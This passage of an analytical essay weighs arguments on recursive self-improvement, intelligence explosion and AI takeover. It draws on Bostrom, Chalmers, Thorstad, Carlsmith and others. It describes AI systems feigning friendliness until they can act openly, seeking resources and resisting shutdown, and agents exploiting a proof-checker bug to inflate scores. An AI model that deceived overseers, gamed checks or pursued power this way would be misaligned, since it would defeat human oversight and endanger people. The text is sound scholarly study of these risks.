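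Identical copies improve a group's performance but don't widen its range, so a million calculators still can't translate. But combining different systems can widen the range. Ten narrow systems, each far beyond humans in a different one of the ten domains, would together have the scores of a superintelligence, provided something could pass each task to the right system. Yampolskiy similarly wrote in 2020 that a single agent with all the abilities of existing AI would on average outperform any person across all possible domains, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. A group can therefore be a superintelligence even if none of its members is an AGI. Superintelligence still implies AGI in this case, because the group as a whole would also be an AGI.

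### Agency and goals

None of the four conditions concerns a system's plans or objectives, so two systems with identical scores can have completely different goals. Two copies of an AI that is more persuasive than any human would both be powerful AI, even if one campaigned for higher taxes and the other for lower taxes. A third copy might write speeches for anyone who asked and otherwise do nothing.

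Some definitions of AGI require the ability to plan. *A Definition of AGI*, for example, lists planning, or devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal, as one part of on-the-spot reasoning. But a system can meet this requirement by planning a stranger's holiday, which is agentic planning in Carlsmith's sense only if it serves the system's own objectives. Even an agentic planner need not have lasting objectives, since Carlsmith allows for a system that has them only while it works on a task.

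If a definition makes agency part of the threshold, any system that meets the threshold is trivially an agent. *Keep the Future Human* defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous systems". An AI that could answer any question better than any expert, but never acted without instructions, would not be AGI under either definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* explains that Morris and colleagues don't require autonomy for any level of AGI, and instead grade it separately as a feature of how people and AI work together. Even a highly autonomous system could have almost any goal, from curing malaria to winning at chess.

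Capability and agency may still tend to occur together in practice. Carlsmith suggests that many of the tasks people want AI to do would benefit from agentic planning, and that training a system to plan may be the most efficient way to make it capable. He also considers whether planning might emerge as a by-product of making AI more sophisticated. These predictions about what developers will build could be right even though no capability threshold implies agency. Genewein and colleagues include advanced AI without agency among the subjects that still need new theories.

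## How crossing one threshold can lead to crossing another

Crossing one threshold can lead to crossing another, even when the first doesn't imply the second. An AI that was better than any human at designing AI systems, but could do nothing else, would be neither an AGI nor a superintelligence. It might still build one, just as an engineer can build a plane without being able to fly it.

Whether crossing one threshold leads to crossing another depends on facts about the world, such as how hard better AI is to design, how much computing power the AI designer has, and whether anyone stops it. This is different from whether one threshold implies another, which depends only on their definitions.

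The improved AI may also be a different system from the one that built it. An AI might rewrite its own program, or it might design a successor with different objectives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that improvement could also come from a research organisation made up of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, in which no AI rewrites itself.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts AI as recursively self-improving only if each system helps produce a successor that can make a similar improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and this continues from one system to the next. An AI that made its own code 30% faster and then found nothing else to improve would not qualify, because one improvement isn't enough to start a self-sustaining process.

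### How one skill could bring the others

Bostrom argues that an AI with the superpower of intelligence amplification could use it to gain all the others. It could improve its own reasoning, which should make it easier to learn hacking, strategy or persuasion. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, notes that this process requires only skills that help increase intelligence. An AI could then start the process without being superior in virtually all domains, and become so as a result.

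Other skills could start this process too. A persuasive AI could talk human researchers into improving it. An AI that was good at hacking could steal computing power, or money to buy some, and one that was good at business could earn the money honestly. These routes would probably be slower, because human researchers would have to do the work until the AI was good enough to take over. The AI would also need enough strategic sense to know what to buy or whom to persuade. Since the largest AI companies already spend billions of dollars, an AI that stole a few million would not speed up research much.

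Even intelligence amplification might not bring the other skills. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which affect the wider economy. A computer can check in seconds whether a program runs faster, so an AI can practise making programs faster millions of times, but it can't practise winning elections this way. AI might therefore become far better than humans at optimising algorithms while hardly improving at politics. But Cunningham and colleagues add that a narrow system might discover a way of learning from very few examples, which would help with almost everything.

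### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

In his 2014 book, Bostrom expressed the speed of the process as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making an AI system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further unit of intelligence requires. As an AI becomes more intelligent, it can contribute more effort to its own design, so optimisation power should rise. Whether progress speeds up depends on how recalcitrance changes.

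Suppose an AI has an intelligence score of 100, does all the design work itself, and has optimisation power equal to its score. If recalcitrance starts at 2, the score rises by 100 ÷ 2 = 50 in the first year. The table shows four ways the process could continue if we recalculate once a year.

| As the score rises, recalcitrance | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
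| Falls in proportion | 100 | 150 | 263 | 607 | 2,449 |
| Stays the same | 100 | 150 | 225 | 338 | 506 |
| Rises in proportion | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
| Rises with the square of the score | 100 | 150 | 183 | 211 | 234 |

When recalcitrance falls, the growth rate rises from 50% in the first year to about 300% in the fourth. When recalcitrance rises with the square of the score, growth slows, even though the AI puts more work into its own design every year. All four cases look identical after one year, so we couldn't tell from a single year of rapid progress which case we were in.

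Constant recalcitrance produces exponential growth, which Benthall counts as an intelligence explosion. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies to this kind of claim that exponential growth can be quite slow. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. Most writers who predict an explosion expect faster growth, like that in the top row of the table. If we recalculated continuously instead of once a year, the score in that row would become infinite after exactly two years. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the formula would have to stop applying before then. Thorstad reports that in Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

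Bostrom uses the history of computing to support the idea that recalcitrance can fall. He supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Each doubling adds twice as much capacity as the one before, so recalcitrance, the effort needed per unit of improvement, must halve with each doubling.

Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant. According to economists he cites, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He also doubts that intelligence grows as fast as hardware improves. Transistor counts increased by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

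Bostrom gives other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Once programmers could run a copy of a human brain on a computer, they might quickly find ways to simplify it. An AI that had read little could also learn from a vast library. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue for long. Bostrom also suggests that a single programming insight might be enough to produce superintelligence. That is possible, but Thorstad says Bostrom gives no evidence that it is likely.

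### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers divided the route to superintelligence into steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for human-level AI, "AI+" for AI that is more intelligent than humans, and "AI++" for AI that is vastly more intelligent. His argument, in outline, is:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
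4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Chalmers allows for conditions that would prevent superintelligence, such as a deliberate decision to slow down. In a reply to his critics, Chalmers (2012) wrote that he expected superintelligence "within centuries" unless such conditions hold.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers thinks they will probably use an "extendible" method, one they can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children regularly produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because parents can't produce superhuman intelligence by trying harder. Programming looks more promising, and the LessWrong entry *extensibility argument for greater-than-human intelligence* says that all known software seems improvable.

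Chalmers gets from AI+ to AI++ by assuming what he calls the proportionality thesis, that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion. An AI 10% more intelligent than its designers could then design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 73 generations, the latest AI would be more than a thousand times as intelligent as the original designers, if such a comparison makes sense. This would take 73 years if each generation took a year, or about six years if each took a month.

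If the gains instead halved with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting point, even after infinitely many generations. The series would never reach AI++, even though every AI in it could design a better one.

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He says that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person led to a very large difference in what they designed, with Turing designing a computer and the average person designing nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the gains would continue. He also says the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more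 intelligent than he was but didn't invent the computer.

### Four pathways from AGI to superintelligence

Chalmers's argument doesn't require any particular technology. Genewein and colleagues are more specific. They describe four pathways from an AGI at about the level of a typical human to a superintelligence that outperforms large groups of experts, and they list what is most likely to slow progress on each.

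| Pathway | What would happen | What could slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers train larger models with more data and computing power | Costs, shortages of chips, energy or good data, limits of current methods, lack of tests for superhuman general intelligence |
| New paradigms | Researchers replace or fundamentally change current methods | New ideas become harder to find, and some may show their value only after expensive large-scale trials |
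| Groups of AIs | Many AGIs divide up work and coordinate | More computing power and energy for each extra member, growing management costs |
| Recursive improvement | AI speeds up the research that produces better AI | Slow experiments and manufacturing, diminishing returns, training on flawed AI-generated data, tests that AIs learn to exploit |

Progress on one pathway can help advance another. For example, a group of AIs might discover a cheaper training method, which would let developers build larger models. Blocking one pathway completely might therefore only delay progress if another stayed open.

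Recursive improvement can happen without AI rewriting its own code. Genewein and colleagues compare three forms of it to ways humans became more capable. AI could improve the designs of later systems, which is like genetic evolution. It could also produce proofs, tools and other useful data for later systems to learn from, as people do with textbooks. Finally, AIs could specialise and use the time they save to support more specialists, much as Einstein could work out general relativity because other people grew his food.

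Learning from AI-generated data has worked well in games. AlphaZero played chess against itself, used search to improve on the moves its neural network first produced, and learned from the results until it was superhuman. It could do this because the rules of chess determine who has won. Most other fields have no such clear test, so a system that learns from its own output may be learning from its own mistakes, and simple versions of this method have made models worse.

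An AI that is good at passing tests may also improve at the wrong thing. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Judged by their scores, the agents would have seemed to be making rapid progress in mathematics. Some of the other agents pointed out the cheating and tried to alert the organisers, but they had no power to stop it.

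Genewein and colleagues also consider whether AI trained on human ideas could come up with fundamentally new ones. They doubt that a modern system trained only on science from before Newton could work out general relativity, however much text it read. If they are right, individual AIs might stay near human level until they could learn directly from experiments, although large groups of them could still get more done than any human organisation.

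### Benthall's objection

Benthall argues that an AI couldn't improve its own intelligence very far because it couldn't improve its predictions very far. Prediction matters to most of the skills in question. A hacker has to predict how a network will respond, and a manipulator how a person will.

He models an AI that predicts by Bayes' rule:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) ÷ P(D)

The AI starts with a prior probability, P(H), that a hypothesis is true. It multiplies this by the probability of seeing the data if the hypothesis is true, P(D | H), and divides by the overall probability of the data, P(D). If it thinks there is a 20% chance that a network is insecure, and an error message appears on 90% of insecure networks and 10% of secure ones, the message should raise its estimate to 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or about 69%.

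Benthall considers four ways the AI might improve such a prediction. It can calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are perfect. It can calculate faster, but only up to the limits of its hardware. It can't intelligently choose a better prior, because the prior is by definition whatever it believed before seeing the data. Finally, it can use better data, but it usually has to get that from the outside world. If the AI in the example has never seen how insecure networks behave, it can't learn this by rewriting its own code.

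However, a limit on improvement prevents superintelligence only if AI reaches the limit first. A perfect calculation can't be improved, but present systems may be so far from perfect that they would become superintelligent long before reaching that point. An AI also couldn't justify changing its own prior (the assumptions it starts with) without evidence, but it could test which designs learn best and give its successor a better prior. Genewein and colleagues add that AI can generate data through simulations, self-play and direct interaction with the world, though a simulation of human behaviour is useful only if it resembles real people.

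Benthall's argument applies most strongly to an AI that improves itself without new resources. He recognises that much of it wouldn't apply to an AI that could buy computers and run experiments. He says that recalcitrance would then depend on the AI's surroundings, and that his arguments don't decisively rule out an intelligence explosion.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he denies that it would then keep improving at an accelerating rate until it was many times more intelligent than we are. He thinks this is an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence, partly because fast growth often slows down. In 1960, for example, one model of population growth predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

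He expects AI progress to slow down partly because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries get used up no matter who does the research.

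Genewein and colleagues accept that research may get harder, but expect the number of artificial researchers to grow too. The eighteenfold increase in research effort on computer chips took more than 40 years. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, developers could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months. Progress can therefore speed up even while each discovery takes more work, as *From Grind to Grasp* also points out. For example, if each discovery took twice as much work as the last, but the number of researchers tripled in the meantime, each would take two-thirds as long as the one before.

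More researchers don't help if something else is holding up the work. Thorstad notes that if we can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can never become more than ten times faster. Suppose a research project takes nine days of thinking and one day of training a model. If an AI did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take one day. Genewein and colleagues agree that experiments and chip manufacturing would limit the pace. Thorstad adds that physical limits, such as the heat that chips produce, would eventually slow improvements in hardware.

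Thorstad's last reason is that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear improvement in chess, Go, weather forecasting and several other tasks. But linear improvement can still cross a threshold. Computers' chess ratings rose gradually, and computers still overtook the best humans. Thorstad's evidence is therefore much stronger against a sudden explosion than against superintelligence that arrives slowly.

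Genewein and colleagues agree with Thorstad that sustained explosive growth is a strong assumption, and that growth in nature usually levels off. They disagree with Thorstad mainly about how much AI might achieve before its progress levels off. If it levels off at twice the ability of the best human experts in every field, Thorstad would be right that there was no explosion, but there could still be a superintelligence.

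### Evidence from AI research

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI system Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, with humans supervising. That figure is for August, up from under 1% in February. The numbers are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

Such a large increase in AI's share of the work needn't make research much faster. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). To double the speed this way, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. The real effect could be larger, because Claude may also speed up work that people lead, or smaller, because Claude's own work takes time. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical report, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of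 progress.

Cunningham and colleagues set out a more exact test. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up without any increase in human researchers, computing power for training or other outside inputs. In their basic model, it would if:

a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage by which researchers' yearly improvement rises when they start from algorithms that are 1% more efficient, leaving aside any help from better AI. Research on other technologies suggests that a is well below 1, which is Thorstad's point about ideas becoming harder to find. The help from better AI depends on c, which measures how much more capable AI becomes as algorithms become more efficient, and b, which measures how much faster research becomes as AI becomes more capable.

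If a is 0.4 and b × c is 0.5, the total is 0.9 and growth fades. If b × c rises to 0.8, the total is 1.2 and growth speeds up, even though ideas are just as hard to find. The values can also change. Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts of growth that end once AI has improved the easy parts of a system. For example, software that is already 50% efficient can at most become twice as efficient.

One estimate of where AI research stands now uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. By that estimate, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to reach that threshold, switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

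The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers faster at all. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

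But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the effect of each point has probably been growing. If each of the first eight points raised productivity by 3% and each of the last eight by 15%, the total increase would also be nearly fourfold. In that case, recent progress could have reached the threshold even though the average is well below it.

The threshold is also uncertain. The 15% figure assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of ten times. With the higher estimate and their other assumptions unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough to cross it. They also assume that research effort triples each year, but it may now be growing faster. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.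 If total effort were growing sixfold a year while algorithms still improved threefold, the threshold would rise to about 25%.

Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they make much difference. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs much more than small ones. If so, an AI that discovered a far better training method might have to wait for someone to build a larger data centre before it could use the method to train a much more capable successor.

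## Would superintelligence be enough to disempower humanity?

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could take over the world, and might well do so if its goals conflicted with ours. He develops the argument over several chapters of his 2014 book, and James Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, complains that it is often unclear what conclusion readers should draw. If we start from the point at which a superintelligence exists, the argument is roughly:

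1. A superintelligence would have, or could soon gain, cognitive superpowers such as hacking, strategizing and social manipulation.
2. An AI with these superpowers could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other means that is large enough for complete world domination.
3. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage could become a "singleton", a single agent that faces no serious rivals and decides global policy alone.
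4. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal.
5. Almost any final goal would give a superintelligence reasons to gather resources and remove threats.
6. Therefore, a superintelligence whose goals conflicted with ours could permanently disempower humanity, and would have reasons to do it.

Steps 1 to 3 are about ability, and steps 4 and 5 are about motive. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, makes the same distinction.

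Superintelligence is sufficient for disempowerment if it makes disempowerment possible. This requires that a superintelligence be able to take power and that it could have a goal that conflicts with ours. Most goals don't have to lead to power-seeking, although disempowerment is much more likely if they do.

*Superintelligence 8*, another guide for the online reading group, describes four stages in Bostrom's takeover scenario. Researchers first build an AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then takes over most of that work, becomes far more intelligent and gains any superpowers it lacked. In the third stage it makes a long-term plan and pretends to be friendly, and in the fourth it carries out the plan openly. If this is right, we could learn nothing about the AI's goals from its friendly behaviour in the third stage, and by the fourth it would probably be too late to stop it.

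### Why a superintelligence might want power

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls the claim in step 4 the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and this skill can serve any goal. An AI could use it to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and might fully understand that people disapproved but not care. Bostrom claims only that such an AI is possible, not that every goal would be equally easy to give an AI.

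Fodor objects that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in different senses at different steps of the argument. Fodor thinks an AI would need nearly the full range of human cognitive abilities to gain all the superpowers, but that the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for the narrower skill of prediction and planning. The full range includes thinking through moral dilemmas and questioning one's own goals, and he finds it extremely unlikely that an AI could do these things well and still care only about paperclips.

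However, someone can be good at moral reasoning without being motivated by it, just as a barrister can argue well for a client she believes is guilty. One of Fodor's readers pointed out that some people with great social skills and a talent for moral philosophy have had terrible desires. Reflection might also lead an AI to a goal we wouldn't like. The same reader imagines an AI that concludes, after much philosophy, that existence does more harm than good, and sets out to end all life. Fodor may be right that a superintelligence would abandon a silly goal, but its next goal could still be bad for us.

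Bostrom calls step 5 the instrumental convergence thesis. An AI with the goal of calculating the digits of pi could calculate more of them if it stayed switched on, kept the same goal and had more computers. Even a modest goal might not limit the resources an AI uses. An AI with the goal of making 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had really made 32, as long as checking didn't set back anything else it cared about.

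The introduction to Steven Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes the psychologist's complaint that stories of AI takeover attribute "a parochial alpha-male psychology" to intelligence itself. He says that despots are a product of natural selection in one species of primate. This is a good objection to the idea that intelligent beings naturally enjoy dominating others, but Bostrom doesn't rely on that idea. He argues that an AI could seek power as a means to other goals, just as someone with no interest in money still needs some to buy a train ticket.

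Bostrom's qualification weakens step 5 more. He says that an AI competing with others of similar power might not find it worthwhile to gather more resources, and that nobody fully understands how rivals would change its reasons for acting. The thesis is therefore most convincing for an AI with no serious rivals. Whether a superintelligence would lack such rivals depends on the steps about ability.

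### Humans, chimpanzees and mice

Humans control the fate of chimpanzees, although chimpanzees are stronger. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom makes the same comparison with gorillas. If a modest advantage in intelligence gave us so much power over other apes, a large advantage might give an AI as much power over us.

But Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees have no such power over mice. Even humans have limited control over some species, such as rats in cities. Carlsmith adds that a single human without education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Humans have shaped the planet by working in groups, with inherited tools and knowledge.

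The computer scientist Ernest Davis makes a similar objection in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Bostrom says that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular increase in power. Davis replies that a much larger increase in brain size and complexity had already taken place before humans appeared, without a similar gain in power. Elephants are far more intelligent than mice but don't rule them, and perhaps a superintelligence would relate to us in the same way.

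One possible explanation for all these cases is that intelligence brings a species little power until it can pass on what it learns and build on it, and a great deal afterwards. Chimpanzees and mice would be below that point. People who lived 20,000 years ago were above it but had only just begun to benefit. A member of the reading group said these people's abilities were closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern person with the internet. Another replied that humans had already spread across the planet by then, which chimpanzees never did.

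If this explanation is right, a lone AI that had to rediscover everything would probably not be very powerful. But an AI that learns from human writing begins with thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. Its copies could also share discoveries faster and more accurately than people. The argument that culture made humans powerful is therefore a reason to expect AI to be powerful too, provided it can use that knowledge as well as we do.

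Carlsmith thinks the most important difference is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people can influence how AI develops. This gives us a chance to build AI whose goals don't conflict with ours, or to keep it under control. But a superintelligence we had lost control of might still be able to take power.

### Authority and trust

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says that many people confuse the two. If intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals in many different areas, he argues, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it is something more like skill with abstract concepts, then the people who have the most of it, such as physicists, are not the most powerful.

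In Patel's view, power comes mainly from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate with you. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and it gives him authority. A twin with the same brain would not have that authority. Intelligence helps societies more than it helps the intelligent person. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain built an empire partly because it had many people like him.

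A commenter replied that one AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and that thousands of copies could work towards the same goals. People who are good at physics are often bad at politics, so a society has to combine different people's talents, while a superintelligence would have nearly all of them itself. Patel's objection is therefore much weaker against a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense than against an AI that excels only at science and programming, which is the kind he thinks current training tends to produce.

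Even a very persuasive AI would have to acquire authority before using it. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models this as an economic problem in which an AI has to invest resources to become more powerful, and must take enough from weaker people before it can take anything from stronger ones. Suppose it needs $1 million to gain control of $10 million, and $10 million to gain control of $1 billion. If it starts with $1,000 and has no way to reach $1 million, it can't use its skill at managing billions.

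But people might give an AI authority voluntarily. A company could let it manage staff, and a government could follow its budget advice because that advice had always been good. Patel himself expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways". If humans lost control of the AI running those firms, humanity could be disempowered even if no single AI had outwitted the world.

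### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also separate capability from power. They argue that the term "superintelligence" conflates how well a system can perform tasks with how much it can change the world, and that humans became powerful by using tools, not through raw intelligence. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they say the distinction between capability and power undermines the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour superfluous.

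Their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, calls superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". They count the tools people use, including AI, as part of human ability, so better AI tends to improve both sides of any comparison between AI and humans. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

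People with AI tools can still lose to a stronger AI. In a chess match that a member of the reading group described, a grandmaster working with an older program lost to a newer program by 3.5 to 0.5. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can far surpass humans at chess but think few real tasks are like it. If strategy or engineering is like chess in this way, giving people weaker AI tools might not be enough for them to keep up. An AI could also get people's help by offering them a good salary, without having to persuade them to act against their own interests.

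Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI. An AI that redesigned itself would still lack permission to run a power station. They favour auditing AI systems, giving each one only the access it needs and building in ways to shut it down. They don't think keeping AI under control this way is particularly hard, even if its goals are bad. Bostrom would presumably answer that a superintelligence could pretend to be safe until people removed the limits.

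Bostrom (2006) wrote in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* that a superintelligence might become "unstoppably powerful" because of its intellectual superiority and the technologies it could develop. He therefore agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that technology matters, but disagrees with them about whether people could stop an AI before it obtained that technology.

### How large a lead would be decisive

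Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

In the discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one member suggested the Spanish conquests in the Americas as an example. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others objected that new diseases and many local allies also helped the Spanish. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between groups of humans, with the AI advising one of them.

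The member who suggested the Spanish conquests also thought that the United States could have dominated the world just after the Second World War, when it alone had nuclear weapons. A critic replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have survived losing a few cities. Grace added that no small group of Americans could have dominated the world, even if the United States could have.

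The group also tried to estimate how much an AI project would have to grow. A team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano said even a 10,000-fold increase would give it only a modest fraction of the world's output, and a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. A team that began with $100 billion would need to become only 100 times as productive to match the first team after its 10,000-fold increase.

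An AI project could try to steal resources it couldn't earn, but Christiano thought governments were more likely to seize a successful AI company's property than the company was to seize theirs. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast increase in AI ability could be decisive, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without such an increase, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

More recent writers also emphasise speed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI improved very quickly. An AI could design many weapons in those months, but factories would still need time to build them.

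A lead also has to be large enough to overcome nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". Subnuclear dominance would let a country defeat rivals while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, whereas a strategic monopoly would end that deterrence. For example, a country that could locate every submarine and mobile missile launcher might be able to destroy its rivals' nuclear weapons before they were used. Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

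*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that no fixed level of intelligence guarantees dominance, because the leader must be far ahead of its rivals for long enough to act. If ten companies built equally capable superintelligences in the same week, none would have a decisive strategic advantage.

However, this objection doesn't show that humans would stay in control. For disempowerment in Carlsmith's sense, it would be enough for AI systems to gain an advantage over humans, even if none of them gained an advantage over the rest. The conclusion that superintelligent AI could disempower us therefore doesn't depend on step 3 or the strongest form of step 2.

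### The case made by Yudkowsky and Soares

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident than Bostrom that superintelligence would disempower humanity. They argue that developers train modern AI instead of designing it piece by piece, so nobody can reliably choose what it will want. They think a superintelligence made this way would probably end up with strange goals that humans had no part in. It would then take the resources we need to live, much as people clear a forest for a road without hating the animals in it.

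Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a superintelligence would defeat humanity. Someone who plays chess against Stockfish can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish. They also compare us to the Aztecs, who couldn't have worked out what European guns would do. A superintelligence might use technology that we wouldn't recognise as a threat, and it could pay or persuade people to do physical work for it.

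The chess analogy is a good reply to anyone who says takeover is impossible because they can't think of a way to do it. But both chess players start with the same pieces. If Stockfish had only a king, a competent amateur with a king and queen would beat it every time. Much better play guarantees victory only if the starting position isn't too bad, and a newly trained AI may begin with no money, no robots and no legal rights.

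Yudkowsky and Soares think the starting position would be good enough for a superintelligence to disempower humanity, because companies connect AI to the internet and want it to do useful work. They may be right, but this is a claim about how people will treat AI, which isn't part of their definition of superintelligence. An AI that meets the definition is much better than any one human, but it might not be able to beat all humans at once from every starting position.

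### Outdoing individuals and outdoing civilisation

Step 1 has a gap, because an AI could outthink every person individually and still have no superpowers. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is usually read as a comparison with individual people, but according to *Superintelligence 8*, he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation.

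If superintelligence means outdoing all of civilisation, step 1 is almost true by definition, and the AI could very plausibly take power unless it was sealed off from the world. But AI would reach this threshold later than the threshold of outdoing individual humans, and the argument wouldn't cover the systems in between.

If superintelligence means outperforming individual humans, the argument that it would be enough to disempower humanity needs further premises about speed, copies and access. Suppose the world has 100,000 computer security experts who each find a tenth as many flaws as the best one. Together they find as many as 10,000 people with the best expert's ability would. An AI that finds twice as many flaws as the best expert would find far fewer than the whole group. Matching the group would take 5,000 copies of the AI, or 500 if each also ran ten times as fast. These numbers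 are invented, and the calculation assumes that the copies don't keep finding the same flaws.

Speed and copies can partly replace each other, but both require computing power, which someone has to supply. The human experts could also run AI of their own. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open research questions what level of intelligence a decisive strategic advantage requires and whether an AI project could gain one through persuasion instead of force.

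Speed and copies wouldn't help an AI take power if it couldn't affect anything outside its own computer. Very few people would build such an AI, because it would be useless to them. Even an AI that only answered questions could influence the world through the people who followed its advice. A company that let an AI run data centres, pay suppliers and write security software would be giving it much of the access it needed to take power.

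## Could AI short of superintelligence disempower humanity?

Even if a superintelligence could take power from humans, it wouldn't follow that disempowerment requires one. Carlsmith's argument doesn't assume superintelligence, and he gives a probability for each step, so we can see how much his conclusion depends on the level of AI capability he assumes.

### Six premises and their probabilities

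The argument concerns APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, make plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand the effects of having power over humans. Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier premises being true. The last column gives the running product of these probabilities.

| By 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
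| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some APS systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and have a large impact, such as more than $1 trillion of damage in total. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Their power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
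| 6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore put the risk of existential catastrophe at about 5% in 2021. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, but the updated report keeps the original figures for the six premises.

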